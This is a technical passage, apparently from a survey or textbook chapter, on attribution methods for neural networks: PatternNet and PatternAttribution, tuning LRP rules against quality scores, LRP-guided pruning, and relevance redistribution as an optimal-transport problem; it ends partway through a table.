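Let $S(x)$ be an estimate of the signal in the input to a neuron with weights $w$ and output $y = w^\top x$, before any ReLU. The estimate should account for the whole output, so $w^\top S(x) = y$. Infinitely many estimates do, since almost any direction works after rescaling. Kindermans and colleagues therefore add a condition on what is left over. If $S$ has captured the signal, the remainder $x - S(x)$ should contain no information about $y$:

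$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\, \text{corr}\big(w^\top x,\; v^\top (x - S(x))\big).$$

The vector $v$ gives the best linear reconstruction of the output from the remainder. A score of 1 means that this reconstruction fails completely.

In the toy model, suppose $y$ and $e$ are independent and have equal variance. The w-squared rule leaves a remainder of $(e + y/2)(1, 1)$. This remainder has a correlation of 0.45 with $y$, so the rule scores 0.55. The true signal leaves $e(1,1)$, which is uncorrelated with $y$, so it scores 1.

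The criterion penalises only signal left in the distractor, so an estimate can score well while still containing distractor. LRP-0's estimate, $S(x) = x$, contains the entire distractor but leaves no remainder that could correlate with the output. The criterion becomes useful once the estimate has a restricted form, such as a single direction per neuron.

With that restriction, $S(x) = a y$ for some fixed vector $a$, called the pattern. The score is highest when the remainder has no covariance with the output:

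$$\text{cov}[x - a y,\; y] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\text{cov}[x, y]}{\text{var}(y)}.$$

In the toy model, the first input's covariance with $y$ equals the variance of $y$, and the second input's covariance with $y$ is zero, so the formula gives $(1, 0)$. Neuroimaging researchers had already used this formula to interpret linear models of brain activity. The formula needs example inputs but no labels, because $y$ is the neuron's own output.

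### Separating active from inactive inputs

Because of the ReLU, a neuron's weights only have to cancel the distractor in inputs that activate it. A single pattern fitted to all inputs can therefore mix two different cases, inputs that activate the neuron and inputs that don't.

In another example, the weights are again $(1, -1)$, totals of 1 and −1 are equally common, and the distractor $e$ averages zero. The inputs are $(1 + e, e)$ when the total is 1 and $(e, 1 + e)$ when it is −1. The linear pattern is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which gives the second input half the relevance, even though that input contains only the distractor whenever the neuron is active.

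The two-component estimator fits one pattern to the active inputs and another to the inactive ones. An explanation needs only the active pattern, since inactive neurons pass nothing back:

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top \big(\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_+$ averages over inputs with a positive total and $\mathbb{E}$ over all inputs. In the example, this gives $(1, 0)$.

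Kindermans and colleagues state that the formula reduces to the linear pattern when the relation between input and output is linear, and so solves their toy model. Both claims require the distractor to average zero. The numerator equals $\mathbb{E}_+[x(y - \mathbb{E}[y])]$, a weighted sum of raw inputs, so it keeps any constant part of the distractor. If $y$ in the toy model is 1 or −1 equally often and $e$ averages 2, the linear pattern is still $(1, 0)$, but $a_+$ is $(3, 2)$. The relevance for an output of 1 is then $(3, -2)$, the same as LRP-0 gave for the input in the table. Distractors inside a network can easily have a positive average, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. In layers where they do, $a_+$ may resemble the typical input that activates the neuron more than the pure signal.

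### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Both methods run an ordinary gradient pass but replace the weights. PatternNet puts the patterns in their place and returns an estimate of the signal in the input's own units, which for a photograph is a colour image. PatternAttribution uses the product of weight and pattern, and returns relevance:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = w_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, R_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the entry for input $i$ in neuron $j$'s pattern.

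PatternNet and PatternAttribution return the same result in the toy model because its first weight is 1. If the signal enters as $y(2, 0)$ instead, the weights become $(0.5, -0.5)$. For $y = 1$, PatternNet then returns $(2, 0)$, the amount of signal in the input, and PatternAttribution returns $(1, 0)$, whose entries sum to the output.

PatternAttribution is a Taylor rule whose root point is the estimated distractor, $\tilde x = x - a y$. The neuron's total at this point is zero because $w^\top a = 1$. The root is found by moving from $x$ along $a$, a direction fitted to data, rather than along the weights as in the w-squared rule.

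A neuron's shares are the same for every image, as under the w-squared rule. The image matters only through which neurons are active and which values max-pooling selects. The shares add up to 1, and the bias gets no share. Even so, the heatmap need not add up to the logit, because any relevance that lands on an inactive neuron is not passed further down.

### The experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues fitted patterns for VGG-16 on the first half of the ImageNet training set. They used the second half to find the vector $v$ in the quality criterion, and computed all results on the 50,000 validation images. Fitting the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs, and computing the criterion took about 24 hours per estimator on one GPU. After that, each explanation takes a single backward pass.

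| Estimator | Quality criterion | Removing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Removes almost no correlation | Worst (random patch order) |
| Weights (w-squared) | Some success in the first layer, near random higher up | Better than the linear pattern |
| Linear pattern | Good in convolutions, weaker in dense layers | Poor, just ahead of random |
| Two-component pattern | Similar in convolutions, best in dense layers | Best by a large margin |
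| Whole input (LRP-0) | Not scored | Slightly better than the weights |

By this criterion, a neuron's weights in the higher layers of VGG-16 were hardly better than a random direction at capturing what drives its output, while fitted directions did much better. This supports the basic argument, since these neurons apparently do have structured distractors to cancel.

For the perturbation test, the researchers divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, replaced them with their mean colour in order of relevance, and recorded the softmax probability of the original class over 100 steps, which covered about 16% of the image. The two-component pattern lowered the probability fastest.

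The linear pattern's result is harder to explain with the theory. The pattern scored better than the weights on the quality criterion but did worse than both the weights and LRP-0 when patches were removed. One likely reason is that the criterion scores neurons one at a time, so a good average score doesn't guarantee a good heatmap. The linear pattern leaves considerable correlation in the dense layers, and since these come first in the backward pass, their errors affect all the layers below.

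The patch test also left out the strongest hand-set rules. It included LRP-0 and the w-squared rule but not z-plus or a composite, so it doesn't show that fitted patterns beat well-chosen hand-set rules.

### Explaining the model or the data

An explanation of a model's computation may need to include distractors. In the toy model, lowering the second input from 2 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 2. If the sensor for that input fails and returns zero, the output rises to 3. Assigning this input zero relevance therefore misdescribes the function.

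The defence is that the second input never changes alone in data of this kind. When $e$ falls by 1, both inputs fall by 1 and the output stays the same. Unlike LRP-0, which describes the parts of the calculation, the pattern describes what makes the output vary across realistic inputs.

The pattern therefore depends on the data as well as the network. If the same weights, $(1, -1)$, receive two independent inputs with equal variance, the pattern becomes $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the relevance for the same input of $(3, 2)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

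Statisticians call an input like the second one a suppressor because it is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) distinguish the features that influence a model from those that are statistically related to the target. Their example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the baseline for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees high relevance on sex may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease.

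Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most uses of explanations need the statistical relation. A hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute may be exploiting that attribute or removing its influence from other inputs, and it is impossible to tell which from the weights alone. They propose that a feature should get importance only if it is associated with the target.

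This is convincing for scientific discovery, where the aim is to learn about the disease, but less so for an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor breaks or the population changes. The cancellation may then fail, and a map that leaves out the distractor would not show that risk. An auditor may need both kinds of map, one to show that the attribute enters the calculation and one to show whether it affects the output.

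PatternAttribution depends on the model's weights as well as the data. A worse model with weights $(1, 0)$ outputs $y + e$. If $y$ and $e$ are independent and have equal variance, its pattern is $(1, 0.5)$, because the second input covaries with the output through $e$. PatternNet would highlight that input even though its weight is zero. PatternAttribution multiplies the pattern by the weights, so the input gets no relevance. Within a layer, an input gets relevance only if it has a nonzero weight and covaries with the neuron's output.

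The dispute also affects how to read the patch experiment. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a linear classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor. LRP, gradients, integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) all assign importance to the suppressor, while PatternAttribution assigns it none. But removing the suppressor also increases the classifier's error. By their formulas, with a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the squared error rises by 1.02 without the informative feature and by 0.25 without the suppressor. A perturbation test therefore gives higher scores to maps that include distractors, so PatternAttribution's success on such a test can't confirm that it left them out.

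### Tests of the maps

Sixt and colleagues included PatternAttribution in their study of maps that don't depend on later layers. In their example, randomising the last layer of VGG-16 only flipped the sign of its map. They also started the backward pass from two unrelated random vectors and measured how similar the results became as they passed back through the network. For PatternAttribution, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. It converged exponentially, though more slowly than with z-plus or PatternNet.

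The formula for the pattern helps to explain this. Since $y = w^\top x$, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix of the inputs multiplied by the weights, which pulls every neuron's pattern towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. For example, suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 9 and 1. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ of two neurons are at right angles, but their linear patterns, $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, -0.1)$, are only 13 degrees apart. Sixt and colleagues found that one direction strongly dominated the patterns in almost every layer of VGG-16.

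In this example PatternAttribution gives both neurons the same shares, 0.9 and 0.1, although the second input raises one neuron and lowers the other. With uncorrelated inputs, each share from a linear pattern is

$$w_i a_i = \frac{w_i^2\, \text{var}(x_i)}{\text{var}(y)},$$

which is never negative. This is the w-squared rule weighted by variance, and it loses the distinction between evidence for and against, much as z-plus does. Only correlations between inputs can produce negative shares.

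Sixt and colleagues proved that maps converge for z-plus but could not prove it for PatternAttribution, and they measured only one set of fitted patterns. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail randomisation tests for reasons other than ignoring the network's parameters. This argument weakens the evidence from the sign flip, but it matters less for the random starting vectors, which test the backward pass directly.

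In one study of brain recordings, close to the field where patterns originated, no explanation method was best in every setting. Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained networks to recognise which facial emotion each of 88 participants was viewing. They removed the features that each explanation ranked highest, retrained the networks and compared how much accuracy fell. They recommend starting with SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input, because it is the easiest to implement.

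Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, report that pattern-based methods gave the best explanations in the earlier linear benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues. In their own benchmark, which has both linear and non-linear tasks, networks classify Tetris-like shapes on noisy backgrounds, and smoothing the noise turns nearby background pixels into suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution showed weaknesses on this benchmark.

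### From layers to neighbourhoods

Gjølbye and colleagues keep the pattern formula but drop the layer-by-layer pass. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and then computes a pattern for that linear model from nearby training examples:

$$a = \frac{\text{cov}_{\text{near}}[x, \tilde y]}{\text{var}_{\text{near}}[\tilde y] + \lambda},$$

where $\tilde y$ is the linear model's output and $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate. They use $\tilde y$ instead of the true label because a pattern for the label would explain the task and not the model.

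A small example shows why one pattern for the whole dataset isn't enough. Let the inputs be $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ independent and centred on zero, and let the model compute $s_1 s_2$. None of the inputs covaries with this product, so the global pattern is zero for all three. Near a particular data point the model is roughly linear, and PatternLocal gives relevance to $x_1$ and $x_2$ but none to the suppressor $x_3$.

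That derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, which suits a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow Gaussian neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost equally in every direction, so the pattern returns to the linear model's weights and the suppressor again appears important. The neighbourhood has to be small enough for the model to be nearly linear and large enough to include the correlations.

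PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods on the benchmark's non-linear tasks. But simple edge detectors, which ignore the network, did as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate over a correlated background. The researchers tuned every method by comparing its maps with the known correct answer, which isn't available for real data. PatternLocal also needs training examples that line up with each other, such as brain scans rather than everyday photographs.

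In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues present PatternLocal and PatternGAM (for additive models) as the recent extensions of the pattern idea to non-linear models. PatternNet and PatternAttribution are still usable. Alber (2019) demonstrates both on VGG-16 in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, but any other network needs its own patterns, fitted to data like its training data.

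## Tuning rules against a quality score

PatternAttribution derives its redistribution rule from data. A smaller change is to keep a hand-written formula and search only for its parameters, trying many values and choosing those whose heatmaps get the best quality score. This score gives the tuning an explicit objective, which hand-made composites lack.

### Setting up the search

Someone first chooses a family of rules, such as the gamma rule, and a search space, such as one γ between 0 and 10 for each layer. They also choose a quality score $Q$ and a set $T$ of tuning images. The search then looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the highest average score:

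$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} Q\big(f, x, R_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the network and $R_\theta(x)$ is the heatmap for image $x$. The last step is to score $\theta^*$ on held-out images that played no part in the search. Without this step, luck inflates the result. If 1,296 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would still appear more than three standard errors above the average. Settings scored on the same images share much of their error, so the real inflation is smaller.

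The two-layer network from the first section is small enough to search by hand. The table applies the gamma rule in both layers. The perturbation score is the ABPC at the input (2, 1). Sparseness is the Gini index at the same input, which is 0 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal relevance and 0.5 when one of them has all of it. The last column is the total change in the two relevances as $x_1$ rises from 0.45 to 0.55 with $x_2 = 1$. This change in $x_1$ takes $h_2$ past its switching point.

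| γ | Relevance of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Perturbation score | Sparseness | Change in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.83, 2.17 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.48, 1.52 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.95, 1.05 | −0.67 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The map is sparsest but least stable at γ = 0. It is most stable at γ = 0.9, where the two inputs receive almost equal relevance. The toolkits' default of 0.25 is not the outright best on any score, but someone who wanted a compromise between the scores might well choose it.

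The perturbation score can't separate the first three rows because it depends only on the order of the inputs. It stays at 0.67 until γ reaches about 0.94, then drops to −0.67. A score that is flat almost everywhere has no useful gradient, so people usually try different settings and compare the scores.

### A grid over four groups of layers

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, ran a grid search on VGG-13 with batch normalisation, a smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided the network into four groups: convolutions 1 to 3, convolutions 4 to 7, convolutions 8 to 10 and the fully connected layers. Each group had its own γ, chosen from six values (0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10). They tried every combination with and without canonisation, giving $2 \cdot 6^4 = 2{,}592$ settings.

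They scored each setting in five ways:

- faithfulness, the AOPC with blurred regions
- localisation, the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box and the share of the box that the top-ranked pixels cover
- complexity, the sparseness of the map
- robustness, how much the map changes under small changes to the image
- randomisation, how similar the map stays when it explains a random other class

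Robustness depended mainly on γ in the lowest convolutions, and the other groups had no effect on it. Randomisation depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers. Both results fit the reasoning behind the hand-made composites, which use the gamma rule low in the network and LRP-0 near the output.

The value of γ in the lowest convolutions that gave the best faithfulness depended heavily on canonisation. Canonisation changes the sum on which γ acts, so a tuned value applies only to the form of the network it was tuned on, and it makes sense to canonise before tuning.

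Each metric had a different best setting, but high values of γ in the lowest layers appeared to help faithfulness, localisation and complexity, because they made the maps less noisy. The plotted results average over the 216 combinations of γ values in the other three groups, so they can't show whether the best γ in one group depends on the values in the others.

Pahde and colleagues also measured the effect of canonisation with fixed rules on 50 ImageNet classes. It usually helped, most of all in DenseNet-121, where the faithfulness of excitation backpropagation rose from 0.15 to 0.31. To canonise that network, they first had to swap each batch normalisation with the ReLU after it by shifting the ReLU's threshold. On EfficientNet-B0, however, faithfulness fell from 0.29 to 0.20 for a composite with α = 2 in the convolutions, and rose only from 0.28 to 0.30 for one with z-plus in the convolutions.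 A rule that works on one architecture can be a poor choice on another, which is a good reason to tune the rules.

### An evolutionary search over every layer

Grids grow quickly. Six values for each of VGG-16's 16 layers with weights would make 2.8 trillion settings. EVO-LRP, the evolutionary search by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). In each round, this algorithm draws candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution over all the parameters at once:

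$$\theta_k = m + \sigma z_k, \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C).$$

Here $m$ is the centre of the distribution, $\sigma$ is the step size and the covariance matrix $C$ sets the distribution's shape. After scoring the candidates, the algorithm moves $m$ towards the best ones, stretches $C$ along the directions in which they lay and adjusts $\sigma$. If a high α in one layer works only with a low α in the next, $C$ comes to include this correlation, and later candidates vary the two together. The algorithm uses only the candidates' ranking, so it works on scores that have no useful gradient.

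Zhang and colleagues used the same rule in every layer but gave each layer its own parameter. For the alpha-beta rule, α could be any value from 1 upwards, with β = α − 1. For the epsilon rule, ε could be between 0 and 1. Each run scored 100 candidate settings per round on its 64 images for up to 300 rounds, or up to 30,000 settings in total. They then evaluated the results on the ImageNet validation set.

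They compared the tuned rules with LRP-0, integrated gradients, GradCAM (a coarse map from the last convolutional layer) and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. Higher scores are better for faithfulness and sparseness, and lower scores are better for sensitivity.

| Method | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, tuned | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
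| Epsilon, tuned | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| GradCAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |

On these figures, the tuned alpha-beta rule scores far better than LRP-0 on all three metrics. Zhang and colleagues state that it beat the baselines on every metric, but LIME has a higher mean faithfulness. However, LIME's standard deviation of 2.07 is nearly as large as that mean.

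Zhang and colleagues define the faithfulness score as the absolute value of a correlation between the relevance of masked features and the network's output after masking. The reported scores can't all be correlations, because the table contains 1.46 and 2.24 and no correlation exceeds 1. Their software may have computed something unnormalised, such as a covariance, which doubles when every relevance doubles. The alpha-beta rule can inflate a map in this way, as it did on the two-layer network with α = 2. If the score is unnormalised, a search with no upper limit on α could raise it without improving the map.

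The printed sparseness formula has a similar problem:

$$\text{SP} = \frac{\sum_i |R_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}.$$

The sparseness score equals 1 when a single pixel has all the relevance and 224 for a perfectly even map of 224 by 224 pixels. It therefore never falls below 1 and is highest for the least sparse map, but Zhang and colleagues state that it lies between 0 and 1. The values in the table must come from another formula, probably the Gini index. Zhang and colleagues also give a range of 0 to 1 for average sensitivity but report 1.16 for LRP-0.

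Scoring a random map, a map multiplied by 10 and a map with its signs reversed takes a few minutes and can catch such errors before tuning starts. A faithfulness score that rises when the map is multiplied by 10 is unsafe to maximise. The score should also fall when the signs are reversed, but the one Zhang and colleagues define would not, because it uses an absolute value.

The tuned epsilon rule has a faithfulness of 0.058, below the 0.086 of LRP-0, even though the search space includes values of ε so close to zero that the rule is practically LRP-0. A search that maximised faithfulness should therefore have done at least as well as LRP-0 on its tuning images. Either the search failed, or its result did not carry over to other images, or the figure comes from a run with a different objective.

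Neither the table nor the text includes hand-made composites as a baseline. LRP-0 is known to do badly on VGG-16, so beating it doesn't show that tuning beats a sensible choice by hand. Zhang and colleagues searched over which rule to use in each layer, but the search took a lot of computation and did not consistently beat tuning a single rule.

The three figures for each tuned rule also appear to come from separate searches, one per metric. Maps tuned for sparseness traced the outlines of objects, whereas maps tuned for faithfulness covered broader regions. To test whether one setting could do well on two scores, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of CMA-ES that looks for the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on both scores at once. One setting reached 1.44 for faithfulness and 0.672 for sparseness, almost the same as the best separate results. The metrics therefore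 conflicted much less here than in the VGG-13 grid, at least on these scores. A general check is to report every score for the same setting, including the scores that the search did not optimise.

Zhang and colleagues also credit the tuning with maps that distinguish competing classes, such as "stole" and "bookshop" in one photograph. But they obtained these maps by subtracting an average over all classes, and the same subtraction could sharpen an untuned map.

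### Fitting a rule to a single image

In *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020) fit the backward pass separately for each image. They replace the usual gradient step at each nonlinearity between convolutions with a small trainable module. The simpler version of the module has one number per channel. The version in their main experiments has one for every position in every channel; it multiplies the incoming signal by these numbers and applies a tanh. The convolutions still use the ordinary gradient step. They multiply the result of this backward pass by the input to get the attribution map.

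To train the modules, Yang and colleagues rescale the map to values $A$ between 0 and 1 and turn it into two soft masks:

$$M_{\text{top}} = 1 - s\big(10(A - 0.75)\big), \qquad M_{\text{bottom}} = s\big(10(A - 0.25)\big),$$

where $s(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. The first mask removes the most relevant pixels, and a pixel with $A = 1$ keeps only 8% of its value. The second does the same to the least relevant pixels. Pixels in the middle keep 92% under both.

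The network then processes both masked images. In the published loss, the score of the intact image appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = f(x \odot M_{\text{top}}) - f(x \odot M_{\text{bottom}}) + \lambda \big( \lVert 1 - M_{\text{top}} \rVert_1 + \lVert 1 - M_{\text{bottom}} \rVert_1 \big),$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. Minimising it makes the class score low without the top pixels and high without the bottom ones. The last term penalises removing too much, since otherwise a mask could simply delete the whole image.

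The map is built from gradients, so training the modules requires derivatives of derivatives. Fitting takes about 3 seconds per image with VGG-16, roughly 600 times as long as Samek and colleagues measured for the hand-made composite, though on different hardware.

Yang and colleagues tested the maps by removing up to 5% of the pixels from 1,000 images. On handwritten digits, all the methods did about equally well. On ImageNet, with VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception-V3, removing the pixels that the fitted maps ranked highest lowered the class score by far the most. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels raised the score only with the fitted maps.

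This success is unsurprising because, apart from the penalty, the loss is the difference that the perturbation test averages to get the ABPC, with the sign reversed and for a single soft removal. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

In a second, more independent test, Yang and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from every image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and retrained a small network from scratch. With 90% of the pixels removed, its accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 59.6% when the same share was removed at random. The fitted maps evidently highlighted pixels that mattered for the task, not only pixels whose removal disrupted one particular network.

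They also tested variations of the method. When the loss did not treat positive and negative pixels separately, the results for removing the least relevant pixels became much worse. Subtracting a reference input, as DeepLIFT does, or changing λ made little difference. When they used an ordinary convolution as the module, the map became meaningless. They suggest that the convolution changed the gradients so much that the map no longer had anything to do with the model.

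That failure points to a problem with flexible modules in general. In the two-layer network, suppose that a module multiplies the signal going back through $h_1$ by $m_1$ and the signal through $h_2$ by $m_2$, without the tanh. At the input (2, 1), the map is

$$(4m_1 - 4m_2,\; 2m_1 + m_2).$$

Setting both multipliers to 1 gives the LRP-0 map (0, 3), and setting them to 0.25 and −0.5 gives (3, 0). Because there are two equations and two free multipliers, we can choose multipliers that give any map. The gamma rule with one shared γ can only produce maps between (0, 3) and (2, 1).

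The weights in the backward pass then don't limit the map. It is whatever mask does best on the objective, and it no longer describes how the network arrived at its score. Nobody has shown that the module with one number per position can reach every possible map in VGG-16, but it has ample freedom, with more than 13 million numbers to fit for an image of 150,528 values.

A useful check is to scramble the weights only in the backward pass and refit the modules. If the new masks lower the class score just as much, the map depends little on the network's own path from output to input. Fitting a mask directly, with no backward pass, would show what the modules add. The simpler module's parameters don't depend on position, so researchers can also fit it on one set of images and apply it unchanged to others, where a real propagation rule should still work.

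### Tuning for pruning

Rules can also be tuned for purposes other than producing heatmaps, such as pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing parts it can do without, such as convolutional filters. LRP assigns relevance to filters as well as pixels, so one can average each filter's relevance over some images and remove the least relevant filters first. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) did this with z-plus in *Pruning by Explaining*. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) searched for a better composite in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*.

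Hatefi and colleagues tuned the rules to maximise the network's accuracy averaged over 20 pruning rates, from 0% to 95%, with no retraining. They searched for the best rule for each of four groups of layers and whether to rank filters by signed or absolute relevance, keeping γ fixed at 0.25 and ε at 0.000001. They began with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to pick promising new ones. After this eliminated 50% to 90% of the search space, they ran a grid search on the rest.

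The table gives the objective for networks that had to distinguish only three ImageNet classes. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, so it has attention heads as well as ordinary linear layers.

| Parts removed | Tuned | Hand-set composite | Z-plus | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters of VGG-16 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Filters of ResNet-18 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Filters of ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
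| Neurons in linear layers of ViT-B-16 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Attention heads of ViT-B-16 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Tuning helped most on the transformer, where z-plus ranked attention heads slightly worse than chance. On the two ResNets, tuning gained only 0.01 over the hand-set composite. Hatefi and colleagues attribute that composite to Kohlbrenner and colleagues but describe it with the rules reversed, using z-plus in the fully connected layers and epsilon in the rest. If they ran it that way, the hand-set composite was already very close to the tuned one.

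In an extensive search, the best composite for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 was the epsilon rule in every layer. The ε is so small that this is practically LRP-0, the simplest rule, which gives poor heatmaps on VGG-16. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that it still works for pruning because intermediate layers have less gradient noise than the pixels, and because summing relevance over a whole filter cancels much of the noise that remains.

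A composite known for faithful heatmaps on vision transformers worked poorly for guiding pruning, and the best composite for pruning gave noisier heatmaps that did worse when the researchers removed parts of the image. A rule tuned for one purpose therefore needs a new test before being used for the other.

Hatefi and colleagues chose the composites by their accuracy on the ImageNet validation set and report no results on a separate test set. This matters little for the large gains on the transformer, but a lead of 0.01 could easily come from picking the best of many settings. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues have since applied relevance-based pruning to large language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025).

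### Keeping the test apart from the objective

Testing on held-out images reduces the risk that a tuned rule scores well by chance, but it doesn't correct a flawed score. If blurring a patch happens to disrupt a network's predictions, the score of a rule tuned on blurred patches will be inflated on new images too. A better test also changes the measurement, for example by tuning with blurred patches and testing with patches from other photographs, or by retraining as Yang and colleagues did. The same test should be run on a good hand-set composite, because LRP-0 alone is too weak a baseline.

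Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) did this on a modest scale in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, which studies networks that take gene activity in a single cell as input. To choose among existing rules, they ran the perturbation test on genes instead of patches and measured the area between the two curves. The better of two rules for attention layers depended on the network. AttnLRP scored 1.28 against 1.20 for the AH rule on a model built on Pythia, but 0.95 against 1.09 on one built on Gemma 2. Gradient times input scored below zero on both, so it ranked genes worse than chance.

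For another network, which predicts how cells respond when someone alters a gene, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ranked the genes using relevance from an independent set of cells. The area between the curves was still 0.49 or 0.51, depending on how they computed the relevance. When they switched off the input that identifies the altered gene, the size of the change in the output had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the relevance LRP assigned to that input. Replacing AttnLRP with the AH rule in part of this network gave nearly the same rankings, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946, so searching over these two rules would have gained very little.

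## Redistribution as the solution of an optimisation problem

The searches in the previous section score a finished heatmap and adjust a rule's parameters. Gibaru and Nyiri's paper of November 2026 optimises the redistribution itself, so the unknowns are the amounts of relevance passed along each connection. The mathematics comes from optimal transport, which studies how to move a quantity from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost, though the main result needs only a flow and a measure of mismatch.

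*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025), avoids the small denominators of LRP-0 by dividing each contribution by the number of inputs instead of by the neuron's total. A neuron with a relevance of 1 and contributions of 10 and −9.99 then passes on 5 and −4.995, instead of the 1000 and −999 it would pass on under LRP-0. These shares add up to 0.005 rather than 1, so the rule does not conserve relevance exactly, whereas the 2026 paper makes conservation a hard constraint.

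### Relevance as a flow

Draw the network as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each nonzero contribution. Let $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ be the relevance that flows down the edge from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. At every hidden neuron, the relevance that leaves must equal the relevance that arrives from the neurons $k$ above:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

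The relevance leaving the explained output must equal that output's score, and none may leave the other outputs. When these equations hold everywhere, the relevance received by the inputs and biases sums to exactly that score, even if some connections skip layers.

The two-layer network from the first section has six edges and three constraints, one for the output and one for each hidden neuron. Three numbers remain free, as before, and choosing them requires a criterion.

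### Measuring the mismatch with a reference

The criterion compares the flow with a reference $\rho$, a number on each edge that comes from the forward pass. Suppose the reference for a neuron is 2 on one edge and 1 on the other, which gives proportions of 2/3 and 1/3. Relative entropy measures how far another set of proportions $q$ departs from the reference proportions $k$:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, k) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{k_i}.$$

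Relative entropy is zero if the two sets of proportions are identical and positive otherwise. An even split has a relative entropy of 0.059 to the proportions 2/3 and 1/3.

For a whole network, Gibaru and Nyiri add up the mismatches of all neurons, weighting each by the total size of the flow that leaves it. If the absolute sizes of the contributions are the reference in the two-layer network, the equal split from the first section has a mismatch of 0.18 at the output, 0.09 at $h_1$ and 0.33 at $h_2$, or 0.60 in total. The rule that splits by absolute size has a mismatch of zero.

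### The theorem

The theorem applies to any reference whose values do not sum to zero at the explained output or at any active hidden neuron. Among all flows that satisfy the constraints, exactly one has the smallest mismatch, and that mismatch is always zero. The minimising flow is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\rho_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} \rho_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

which is an ordinary LRP pass with the reference in place of the contributions.

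The proof is short when the reference has no negative values. If the total mismatch is zero, every neuron must split its relevance in the reference proportions. The output's relevance is known, so its proportions determine how much relevance each neuron in the top hidden layer receives. That layer's proportions then determine the amounts one layer down, and so on to the inputs. The resulting flow conserves relevance because the fractions at each neuron add up to 1.

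Each of the three classical rules is the unique minimiser for its own reference:

| Rule | Reference for the edge between $i$ and $j$ | Condition on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $z_{ij}$ | Contributions do not sum to zero |
| Z-plus | $z_{ij}^+$ | At least one positive contribution |
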